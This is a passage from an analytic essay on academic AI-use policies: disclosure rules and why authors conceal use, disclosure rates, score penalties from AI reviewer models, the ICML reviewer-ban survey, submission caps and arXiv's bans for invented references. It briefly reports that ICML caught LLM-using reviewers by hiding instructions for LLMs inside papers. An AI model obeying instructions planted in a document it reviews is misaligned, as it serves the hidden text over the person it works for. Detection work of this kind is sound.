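Journals have similar rules. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript. Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of 13 medical journals, has required every author to answer questions about AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required disclosure, while only 27 banned authors from using AI.

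### Why silence should give authors away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why people might reveal unflattering facts even if no rule forces them to, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose that five authors have all used AI, and that readers would rate their care at 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 if they knew how thoroughly each had checked the results. If nobody discloses anything, readers assume the average, 50. The authors at 100 and 75 gain by describing their checks. Readers then assume that the remaining three average 25, so the author at 50 gains by disclosing too, and then the author at 25. Only the author at 0 stays silent, and readers can infer that rating from the silence.

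Unraveling can stop early if disclosure carries a penalty. Suppose readers take 30 points off any paper whose authors discuss their AI use, however careful they were. The author at 50 would get 20 by disclosing and 25 by staying silent with the two authors below, so disclosure can end with the top two. If readers took off 70 points, even the most careful author would stay silent. But a small penalty isn't enough to prevent unraveling. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), preventing it requires that disclosure leave some people worse off than if everyone assumed the worst about them.

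The theory also assumes that nobody can lie. A venue usually has no easy way to check an author's account of how they used AI, so the author at 0 can copy the most careful author's statement. Readers who know this have little reason to believe either statement.

Finally, readers must know that a silent author has something to disclose. If disclosure is optional, an author who says nothing may have used no AI or may never have read the rule. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that many journals require authors to disclose AI editing but not AI grammar checks, and that authors can't easily tell the two apart.

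### How many authors disclose

Few journal authors disclose AI use, even when asked directly. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, although the monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

The table adds figures from other fields. The engineering figures come from *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which counted only statements about AI help with the text. Two others come from *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* and from *Lexical Diffusion*, which studied the journal *Ophthalmology Science*. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, counted statements at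 ICLR and at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference.

| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Leading journals, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | 0.1% |
| Engineering articles from IEEE and from Wiley, 2025 | 1.4% each |
| Medical education journals | 2.5% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 | 2.7% |
| *Ophthalmology Science*, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Engineering articles from Elsevier, 2025 | 7.0% |
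| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, all submissions | 64% |

Actual AI use is much higher than the journal figures. He and Bu estimated that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI text for each one that disclosed AI use. That ratio is probably too high, because they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, and some journals put them elsewhere.

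The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use and ran a detector on submissions to ten of its journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that the detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI.

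Detectors miss some AI use too. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found AI text in 11.2% of *JAMA Network Open* articles by March 2025, but the detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used an LLM. In some of the rest, authors may have used the LLM too lightly for its use to be detectable.

How a venue asks seems to matter. In engineering, Elsevier's articles were five times as likely to carry a statement as those from IEEE or Wiley. ICLR's much higher rate may reflect its rule, or machine learning researchers may be less embarrassed about using AI. Even so, about 6,900 submissions to ICLR 2026 had no statement. Some of their authors presumably hadn't used an LLM, but the others faced little risk of a penalty. ICLR desk-rejected only 779 papers in total, and says it enforced its LLM policies largely by looking for invented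 references and AI-generated reviews.

### What the statements contain

A statement can satisfy the rule and still reveal very little. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the ICLR 2026 statements mentioned editing the text, 16.1% mentioned code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. They also asked 109 computer scientists which uses authors most need to disclose. Synthetic data ranked first, and editing for readability ranked near the bottom. Editing may appear in more statements because authors use AI for it more often, but it is also the easiest use to admit.

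Ninety-five ICLR submissions stated, in identical words, that the LLM only improved the language, that the authors developed all the ideas, and that they take full responsibility. Shared authorship doesn't explain the repetition. The statement may be accurate for any one of these papers, but it is hard to believe that it is accurate for all 95, or that the authors gave the wording much thought.

The compulsory statements for 2027 are more informative. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of them, chosen at random, and none said the work was done without AI. One described AI only as part of the paper's method. Of the other 159, 61 reported using AI only for writing and similar tasks, 37 reported using it for code as well, and 37 reported using it to help with ideas, analysis or proofs. The remaining 24 reported that AI had done some of the research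 largely on its own.

About 62% of these authors therefore disclosed more than writing help. ICLR's list of tasks may have prompted them to be more specific, but AI agents also improved a lot between the two deadlines. Many statements were still vague. "Assist with writing this paper", for example, could mean correcting grammar or writing the whole text.

### What authors lose by being honest

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants judged people such as professors, managers and analysts, and organisations such as investment funds. In every experiment, they had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The resulting paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that making disclosure compulsory didn't remove this loss of trust. The loss was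 smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. Let *D* be what an author loses by disclosing, *E* the loss if someone else exposes the AI use, and *q* the chance of exposure. Concealment pays if

*qE* < *D*.

If being caught hiding AI use harms an author three times as much as disclosing it, an author who cares only about these harms will hide it unless the chance of being caught is above one in three.

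Most of the participants weren't judging research, and scientists may react differently. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared abstracts written by people, written by an LLM, and written by people then edited by an LLM. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, machine learning experts who knew which was which rated all three versions higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the LLM-edited version most often. A clear account of AI use may reassure readers who suspect it anyway.

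Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's score, or compared the ICLR 2026 statements with the papers' scores. Pangram found that ICLR papers with more AI text received lower scores, but it measured the text, not disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected a larger share of papers with detected AI text before review. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) describes this as a bias against "stated AI usage", but Evanko and Di Natale's study didn't measure statements either. The flagged papers may also have been worse.

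The best evidence on AI-use statements is about AI reviewers. Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only that statement. Different versions said that the authors had used no AI, had used it for writing, code or research help, or had let an AI agent plan and run the experiments while they reviewed each step. An extreme version said that AI had done everything. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews or ratings, scoring papers from 0 to 10.

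Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's scores. Three of the six models gave significantly lower scores when the authors disclosed using a research agent, and the largest drop was 0.48 points, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All six gave lower scores when the authors disclosed that AI had done everything, but that was also the only statement of AI use in which the authors didn't take responsibility for the paper.

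Even a small drop in rating can matter for a paper near the cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that one AI model rates highest. For the models that penalised the agent statement, switching one accepted paper to that statement raised its chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points, beyond the effect of reviewing it again. The effect would probably be smaller at real conferences, which use several reviewers and an area chair. Still, an author who let an agent run the experiments and checked every step would do better to write that AI "assisted" with them.

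Some required disclosures can also reveal who the authors are. ICLR 2027, for example, requires authors to disclose translation. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing AI translation may show reviewers that authors aren't native English speakers, and suggest hiding such disclosures during review.

### What reviewers at ICML admitted

ICML's experiment with two policies on LLM use shows how reviewers behave when a rule relies largely on their word. One policy banned LLMs. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Among reviewers willing to follow either policy and whose papers allowed both, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use.

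The ban had some effect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews from the first group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the second. But if everyone had obeyed the ban, nearly all of the first group's reviews should have been human-written.

The organisers then sent an anonymous survey to reviewers and area chairs, and 1,486 people replied. Of the 732 respondents who reviewed under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Of the 425 who reviewed under the limited policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted a forbidden use, such as asking an LLM for ideas for feedback or having it draft part of the review. These figures cover all reviewers who answered, not just those in the randomised groups, so the difference doesn't show that a ban works better. Reviewers under the ban also had only one way to break their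 rule, using an LLM at all, while those under the limited policy had several.

The true rates may be higher because the survey left out people ICML had already caught, and 41% of respondents had won ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Those who admitted possible misuse often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure where the limits were. Agarwal and colleagues note that the reviewers ICML punished had explicitly agreed to the rules beforehand.

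If the survey's 22.5% applies to all of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, about 2,500 of them broke it without ICML noticing. ICML caught 398 reciprocal reviewers by hiding instructions for LLMs in the papers, which would put a violator's chance of being caught at roughly one in seven. If authors who concealed AI use faced the same odds, exposure would have to harm them about seven times as much as disclosure before honesty was in their interest. Their odds of being caught are probably lower, because a venue can't hide instructions in a paper before its authors write it.

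Disclosure rules are easier for authors to follow than the ban was for ICML's reviewers, because authors can keep using AI as long as they disclose it. Rules also influence many people who could easily break them. Of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the policy. A required statement can therefore get useful information from people who want to follow the rules, but it is a poor way to catch those who don't, because people who admit a violation in an anonymous survey may well deny it on a form with their name on it.

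### Rules that could reward honesty

Some current rules create more work for people who disclose AI use. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who disclose using an LLM to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM, while reviewers who conceal it submit only the review. One journal policy, reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, lets the journal ask authors who use AI for their prompts and outputs. These records make a disclosure easier to check, but an author who denies using AI is much less likely to have to produce them.

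Requiring a statement from everyone, as ICLR 2027 does, at least prevents authors from staying silent. It should also reduce the stigma of admitting ordinary uses, since readers see that nearly everybody has something to disclose. If every paper lost the same number of points for disclosing, the ranking of papers wouldn't change. But authors can still understate what AI did, so the requirement mainly helps those who used AI in ways that reviewers already accept.

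Venues could instead ask what the authors checked, which is closer to what readers want to know. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility and 62% expected an account of human oversight, while fewer than half wanted the name of the AI model. ICLR already invites this kind of detail in its 2027 template, which gives the example of two authors testing the LLM's code. A venue could go further and ask specific questions of every author, including those who used no AI.

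| Question to authors | What could prove a "yes" false |
|---|---|
| Did AI only polish the text? | Rarely anything |
| Has an author opened every cited work? | A reference that doesn't exist |
| Do all reported numbers come from completed experiments? | A leftover note that describes them as simulated |
| Does the submitted code produce the main results? | Running the code |

Careless authors could answer "yes" to everything, just as 95 papers carried the same statement. But a false answer about references is far easier to expose than a false answer about AI. In the earlier example, the reference check caught 80% of papers with invented references. At that rate, authors can expect to lose by lying if exposure would harm them more than 1.25 times as much as the lie would benefit them, compared with seven times for a false answer about AI. Often the simplest way to answer truthfully would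 be to do the check, which might take an afternoon for references but much longer for code.

This also suggests punishing false statements but not AI use itself. An author who discloses that an agent ran the experiments would face no penalty from the venue, and reviewers would know to look closely at the code. An author who claimed to have opened every reference but cited a paper that doesn't exist could face desk rejection or a public entry in the record. The false claim would make it harder to excuse the reference as an oversight.

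The NeurIPS position-paper track did something similar when it applied a lower detector threshold to authors who had denied or not declared AI use. However, it relied on AI-text scores, and it treated authors who forgot to declare AI use the same as those who lied about it.

Harsher penalties for undisclosed AI use could also discourage valuable uses of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use but can't always detect it, and in some conditions, penalties high enough to end concealment would have this effect. Penalties for false claims that work was checked shouldn't, because an author can avoid them by checking the work or by admitting that nobody did.

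Venues could also control who sees the statement, and when. Leysen and colleagues suggest withholding it from AI reviewers. Human reviewers could see it after giving their first scores, and the public could see it with the paper after review. That would protect honest authors from a reviewer's first reaction, but a reviewer who didn't yet know that AI had written a proof might read it too quickly.

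## Do submission limits work better than publicity?

Publicity does little to deter authors who have no reputation to lose, and a careless author can copy a careful author's AI-use statement. A submission limit avoids both problems because the venue refuses to review an author's extra papers. It also takes effect before reviewers have spent any time, and it works even if nobody reads a public record. But organisers apply limits without judging the papers, so a limit can keep out good papers and let in bad ones.

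### What the limits count

STOC will take at most five submissions from each author in 2027. ICLR allows 20, and CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, allows 25. ICLR and CVPR also limit newcomers much more strictly. Each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, so a newcomer with an experienced co-author is exempt. ACL Rolling Review allows 20 papers in each reviewing cycle, but only five as first author.

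Journals take papers all year, so they limit submissions over a set period. According to the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), one scholar sent the journal six manuscripts in four months. Since November, the journal has limited each author to three submissions in any 12 months, although an author may ask to submit a fourth once a year.

The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, or JPART (2026), received about 45 to 50 manuscripts a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. That July, it began a one-year trial of two limits. From 2027, an author may submit up to three manuscripts per calendar year, or only two if the editors desk-reject both. For 2026, each limit is one higher.

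arXiv introduced a limit of two papers a month on October 1, 2026, after a month in which submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably submit. It applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

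| Venue | Limit | Period | Whose allowance a paper uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20, with at most one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors | One conference | Every author's |
| CVPR 2027 | 25, with at most one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors | One conference | Every author's |
| STOC 2027 | 5 | One conference | Every author's |
| ACL Rolling Review | 20, with at most 5 as first author | One reviewing cycle | Every author's |
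| TMLR | From 2 single-author papers to 9 papers with nine authors each | One year | Every author's, but less of it when there are more authors |
| AJPS | 3, or 4 with permission | Any 12 months | Every author's |
| JPART, from 2027 | 3, or 2 if editors desk-reject both | Calendar year | Every author's |
| arXiv | 2 | One month | The submitter's only |

Each of these limits covers a single venue. AJPS advises prolific authors to send it only their most suitable manuscripts and submit the rest elsewhere. Someone with twelve unchecked manuscripts could send three to each of four journals, and reviewers as a whole would still have all twelve to read.

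### How a limit changes an author's decision

In the earlier model, a submission limit can do something that publicity can't. When rejections are private, the same effort produces either one careful paper with an expected gain of 10 or twenty careless ones with an expected gain of 4 each, for a total of 80.

Publicity barely changes this choice for someone with an *R* of 5, who would gain 61 from the careless papers and 9.3 from the careful one. But if the venue allows each author only two submissions, the careless papers bring in 8, and one careful paper is the better choice. JPART makes a similar argument for its cap, saying that when authors can submit only a few papers, each one is worth more to them, so they have more reason to check it.

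The limit has to be low for this to work. With a limit of three, the careless papers gain 12 and are again the better choice, and a limit of 20 makes no difference. These numbers are invented, but for a real author who can produce a paper in an afternoon, the limit would also have to be very low for careful work to be the better choice.

A limit also doesn't affect people who can't or won't write a careful paper, because they still gain 4 from their first careless submission. If 10,000 of them submit one paper each, a limit on papers per author won't reduce the total.

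### ICLR's evidence about new authors

ICLR based its rule for newcomers on the 2026 papers that had no author on the reviewing committee, about 20% of submissions (3,900 papers). It desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Some of these papers may have experienced authors who were qualified to review but did not serve.

These figures don't quite match. A quarter of 3,900 is about 980 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. ICLR probably calculated the two numbers differently, for example by leaving some invalid submissions out of the 779.

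Taken at face value, the shares imply that ICLR accepted about 16% of the fully reviewed papers with no author on the committee, compared with 31% of other papers. The 16% would be roughly 460 papers, which fits ICLR's remark that many papers in this group were excellent.

The new rule would have blocked only a small part of this group. About 60% of the papers came from authors who had submitted only one such paper, which the rule allows. If the other 40% came from authors who had submitted two each, the rule would have blocked half of those, or about 780 papers (4% of all submissions). ICLR would have desk-rejected some of them anyway, so reviewers would have had about 3% fewer papers to read. The reduction could be larger in 2027, when ICLR expects more papers without a qualified reviewer.

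A limit would have blocked some good papers. ICLR accepted about 12% of the whole group, so blocking 780 papers from it at random would have excluded about 90 that were accepted. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because authors would choose which paper to submit. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* cites evidence that authors can rank their own papers fairly well, although co-authors don't always agree.

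ICLR's limit of 20 submissions per author affects hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they chose a high number because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a lower limit at short notice might have harmed them. The limit also closes a loophole in the newcomer rule. Without a limit, a qualified reviewer could exempt any number of newcomers' papers by becoming a co-author.

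AJPS's much lower limit could keep out a good article by an author who would never have published more than one there. Its editors consider the cap very unlikely to exclude suitable work because, as far as they know, nobody has recently published more than three articles there in 12 months. But authors don't know in advance which manuscripts the journal will accept. If each has a 10% chance, someone who submits six has a 47% chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 27% for someone who submits three.

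### Charging less for papers with more authors

Most limits count a paper the same whether it has one author or nine, even though nine authors share responsibility for their paper. If limits instead divided each paper equally among its authors, someone allowed two solo papers could submit 18 by adding eight names to each.

In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Nihar Shah, who is also an editor-in-chief of TMLR, derives a charge that is generous to collaborations without rewarding authors who add names. He starts with a model of how readers divide the credit for a paper, which surveys in several fields support. The first author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/*H*, where *H* is the harmonic number

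*H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*.

A first author therefore gets all the credit for a single-author paper, about 55% with two co-authors and 35% with eight.

Suppose each author has a budget of *k*, and a single-author paper costs 1. Working alone, an author can submit *k* papers and earn *k* units of credit. If adding names reduces the charge to *f*, the same author can submit *k*/*f* papers, each worth 1/*H*. Adding names doesn't increase the author's total credit if

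(*k*/*f*) × (1/*H*) ≤ *k*, which means *f* ≥ 1/*H*.

Lower charges are better for genuine collaborations, so Shah chooses the lowest one that meets this condition, 1/*H*. He then adds a fixed amount, because every author benefits from a submission and contributes to congestion, however many co-authors there are. Organisers choose how many papers an author may submit alone (*N*₁) and a ceiling that no number of co-authors can raise (*N*∞). Each author starts with a budget of *N*₁, and a paper costs each of its authors

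*N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞)/*H*.

With limits of 2 and 20, this is 0.1 + 0.9/*H*. The table compares it with the settings TMLR uses.

| Authors on every paper | *H* | Charge with limits of 2 and 20 | Papers allowed | Charge at TMLR | Papers allowed at TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.59 | 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.22 | 9 |

Under Shah's original rule, the allowance grows slowly with the number of authors per paper. Even with 100 authors on every paper, an author could submit only seven papers, far below the ceiling of 20. TMLR wanted to allow nine papers with nine authors each, so it uses a more generous version that replaces each fraction 1/*j* in the harmonic number with 1/*j*ᵖ, where *p* is about 0.54 under TMLR's settings. Reviewers and action editors get double the allowance, from four single-author papers to 18 with nine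 authors each.

This generosity makes it worthwhile again to add names. A first author who adds eight names to every paper can submit nine papers to TMLR and earn the credit of about 3.2 single-author papers, compared with 2 when working alone. Shah acknowledges that the general version of his rule doesn't always prevent this.

However, the added authors use up their own quotas too. Nine people writing alone can submit 18 papers to TMLR between them, but only nine if they put all nine names on every paper. Adding authors therefore increases the number of papers only if those authors wouldn't have used their own quotas. TMLR also requires every author to have an OpenReview profile and to have contributed substantially to the work. It may impose a lifetime ban on anyone who creates duplicate accounts to get around the quota.

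Submission limits can take some account of quality. Shah suggests that journals could return part of the submission budget a paper used when they accept it. Even if TMLR returned all of it, and made decisions quickly enough for authors to use it again that year, careful authors wouldn't get many more submissions. With a yearly budget for two single-author papers, an author with a 5% chance of acceptance could expect to submit about 2.1 papers a year, and one with a 30% chance about 2.9.

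JPART's limit on desk rejections could have a stronger effect. If its editors desk-rejected 70% of careless manuscripts and 20% of careful ones, two desk rejections in a row would stop 49% of careless authors after their second manuscript but only 4% of careful ones. JPART would in effect be acting on an author's reputation without making anything public. At TMLR, a desk-rejected paper counts the same toward the budget as any other.

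### What has happened so far

arXiv's limit didn't prevent another record. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap. That was 4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged about 3% a month.

A single month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with the season and might have risen further without the cap. But one would expect this result if most of the growth came from people who submit one or two papers a month, or if members of prolific groups took turns submitting.

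TMLR announced its quota on June 17, 2026, and no figures on its effect seem to be available yet. On December 1, it announced that from January 2027 it will also interview some authors and expect more ambitious papers. A project that someone could complete by giving an AI agent a few generic prompts will no longer meet its standard. Each author will also have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research, and TMLR will publish these explanations if the authors' names become public.

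The editors want researchers to pursue larger goals instead of producing one paper after another. A quota can slow that production, but authors could still fill the quota with papers that an agent wrote in an afternoon.

ICLR's submissions tripled despite its new limits, though the total might have been higher without them. JPART will review its trial in June 2027, looking at the number of submissions, desk rejections, reviewers' workload and how authors respond.

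### Matching papers to reviewers

Limiting how many papers each author can submit doesn't guarantee that a venue will have enough reviewers, because the number of authors can keep growing. ACL Rolling Review has adopted a rule that limits the total number of submissions instead.

ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose 62%, from 10,518 in the January cycle to 17,087 in May. The number of qualified reviewers rose only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636, and the number of area chairs rose by nine. The organisers assigned extra reviewing to authors who had already submitted, and later apologised for not warning them. They said the problem was that too many people had submitted papers in good faith, although their September announcement also mentions outright spam.

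Since October, ACL Rolling Review has accepted only as many papers for review as its reviewers can handle. Each submission has to name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or area chair. This person doesn't have to be an author, but must vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference, and can support at most two papers. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for any remaining capacity, and the organisers desk-reject those not drawn.

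Someone who supports two papers may have to write up to ten reviews, five for each paper. A paper that needs fewer than five therefore leaves some capacity for the lottery. In May, about 38% of submissions (6,500 papers) came without a reviewer, and the other 10,600 came with one. The table shows how the lottery would have worked if each of those 10,600 had supplied five reviews.

| Reviews needed per paper | Reviews left for the lottery | Chance that a paper in the lottery gets reviewed |
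|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,200 | 100% |
| 4 | 10,600 | 41% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Newcomers' chances of getting a review therefore depend on how much extra work other people do. ACL Rolling Review considered guaranteeing each newcomer one review, as ICLR does, but concluded that it didn't have the capacity, because even one paper per newcomer had overloaded its reviewers in May. Its rule instead limits the total number of papers reviewed, so some newcomers get no review however good their papers are, while ICLR protects a newcomer's first paper but doesn't limit the total.

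The requirement to find a supporter might filter out careless papers, which the lottery can't do. An experienced researcher has good reason to read a stranger's paper before agreeing to write up to five reviews for it. ACL Rolling Review may also penalise or ban people who repeatedly endorse poor work. The requirement favours newcomers who know an experienced researcher, so the organisers plan to match others with mentors. They have also broadened the qualifications for reviewers and will let people with a strong reviewing record but too few publications apply to qualify.

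A venue can also charge for submissions. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* notes that IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, charged $100 per submission but waived the fee when none of a paper's authors had submitted another. A fee of this size would discourage someone from submitting twenty careless papers in the hope that one would get in, unless an employer paid, and large laboratories could pay for as many submissions as they wanted. Because of the waiver, the fee wouldn't deter people who each submit only one careless paper.

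### Who loses a place

Limits that count against every author can harm junior researchers who share a supervisor. If a professor coauthors a paper with each of five students and all of them want to submit to AJPS, the first three can submit and the professor can request permission for a fourth. The fifth student has to wait, choose another journal or leave the professor's name off the paper. AJPS replies that even a large laboratory is unlikely to produce more than three papers a year that suit the journal. Even if that is true, the limit could hold back the fifth student's paper when it is the best of the five.

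ACL Rolling Review's separate limit on first-author papers reduces this problem. In computational linguistics, the first author usually does most of the work, and few people could do that carefully for more than five papers in one cycle. A professor can still co-author up to 20 papers led by different students.

The newcomer rules also affect experienced researchers from other fields. CVPR's list of qualifying venues includes computer vision, machine learning, robotics and computer graphics venues, but none in medicine or computational linguistics. A radiologist with decades of publications in medical journals could therefore submit only one paper without a qualified co-author. CVPR also counts only publications listed in an author's OpenReview profile, so someone who forgets to import them could lose submissions.

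ICLR admits that its rule may hurt researchers like these. It is also concerned about junior authors with several good papers that earlier venues rejected after poor-quality reviews. Those rejections leave them with more papers to resubmit and without the publication that would exempt them from the limit.

The newcomer rules also give authors a reason to list qualified reviewers on their papers. ICLR warns that some reviewers may offer "gift authorships", joining papers to which they contributed nothing so that the real authors can submit more than one paper. It is looking for these arrangements and has asked people to report them. ACL's rule is a more honest option because it lets a qualified person support a paper without claiming to have written it.

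Publicity could make gift authorship less attractive. In the earlier model, a reviewer with an *R* of 80 who lends their name to a careless paper has a 5% chance of sharing in an acceptance worth 100, so the expected gain is 5 when rejections are private. If rejections are public, the expected harm to the reviewer's reputation is 15.2, which outweighs that gain.

Reviewers who lend their names to papers at ICLR face this risk. The risk is lower at CVPR, which never makes its reviews public. But publicity would not stop reviewers from joining better papers. When rejections are public, a reviewer who joins a paper with a 30% chance of acceptance still has an expected gain of 18.8, even without doing any of the work.

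## What do bans and tests of understanding add?

Bans and tests of understanding target carelessness more directly than submission limits do. A venue can ban authors when it finds proof that they didn't check a paper, or ask authors to explain a paper before it goes to reviewers. Neither requires the venue to name anyone publicly.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. AI-written prose alone isn't enough for a ban. His examples of such evidence, reported by 404 Media, include nonexistent references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to replace illustrative data with real numbers.

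After the one-year ban, arXiv can require authors to get their papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before it will post them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that whether it does so depends on the reason for the ban, and that it typically lifts the requirement after three papers. The requirement shifts work to conference and journal reviewers, who have to check papers by authors arXiv's moderators no longer trust.

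arXiv uses a program to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a penalty, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final. arXiv's general procedure for declined papers, *Appealing a moderation decision*, suggests how this might work. Authors explain their case through a support website, most appeals take no more than two weeks, and authors who lose can't appeal again.

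arXiv doesn't seem to have published how many people it has banned. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, mentions only that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references. Submissions rose from about 30,000 a month between March and July to 40,000 in September, so the announcement didn't stop the growth, though it may have persuaded some authors to check their references.

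### The chance of getting caught

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in papers from arXiv and three other repositories. By a conservative estimate, the papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. These were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the problem of enforcement in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). He expects thousands of arXiv papers a year to contain invented references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few of the authors responsible, the rest have little reason to change.

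A severe penalty can make this worse, because moderators must spend longer on each case. Suppose that 5,000 papers a year contain invented references and moderators can spend 500 hours on penalties. If each 12-month ban takes five hours, including the appeal, they can deal with 100 papers, and an author has a 2% chance of being banned. If a two-month suspension took half an hour, they could deal with 1,000 papers, and the chance would be 20%. The author's expected penalty would rise from 0.24 months to 0.4. Quicker decisions would include more mistakes, but each mistake would do less harm.

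Even a low chance of detection adds up for people who submit many papers. At a 2% chance per paper, someone who posts one careless paper will almost certainly escape, but someone who posts 24 in a year, the most arXiv now allows, has a 38% chance of getting caught at least once. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature that he has informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. If he is right, a few hundred bans could remove a lot of it.

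A ban, like a bad reputation, does little to deter someone who wants to publish only one paper. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI reviewing company, pointed out to Nature that banned authors can also take their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't justify letting them post on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together. Platforms could privately share lists of banned authors, as ICML may already do with its list of people who violated its ethics standards.

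### Penalties that fall on co-authors

ICML 2026 imposed a smaller penalty on reviewers who broke its rules on AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that 506 reviewers who were barred from using LLMs used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. It also desk-rejected 497 papers whose reciprocal reviewers had broken the rule.

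ICML didn't use ordinary AI-text detectors, and a person checked every case. Its method could catch only careless violations, such as copying an LLM's answer straight into a review. The earlier estimate suggests it caught about one violator in seven.

Suppose an LLM saves a reviewer the twelve hours that four reviews take, and the reviewer's own paper has a 30% chance of an acceptance worth 200 hours. Losing the paper would then mean an average loss of 60 hours, but a one-in-seven chance of getting caught reduces the expected loss to less than nine hours. A reviewer who cared only about time would break the rule. The same penalty would deter that reviewer if the chance of getting caught rose above one in five.

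Most of the 497 papers presumably had other authors, who lost their place because of a review they hadn't written. These co-authors could hardly have prevented it, since reviewers aren't supposed to show them confidential reviews. Joint punishment makes more sense for invented references, because any author can check the reference list before submission.

arXiv usually holds every co-author responsible. ScienceAlert objects that this is harsh when dozens of specialists each work on one part of a paper and trust the others to do the same. It adds that arXiv doesn't ban people for other bad practices, such as using poor evidence. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands. It would ask the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper. arXiv also doesn't blame people whose names someone added without their consent, and strangers have sometimes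 added an entire collaboration this way.

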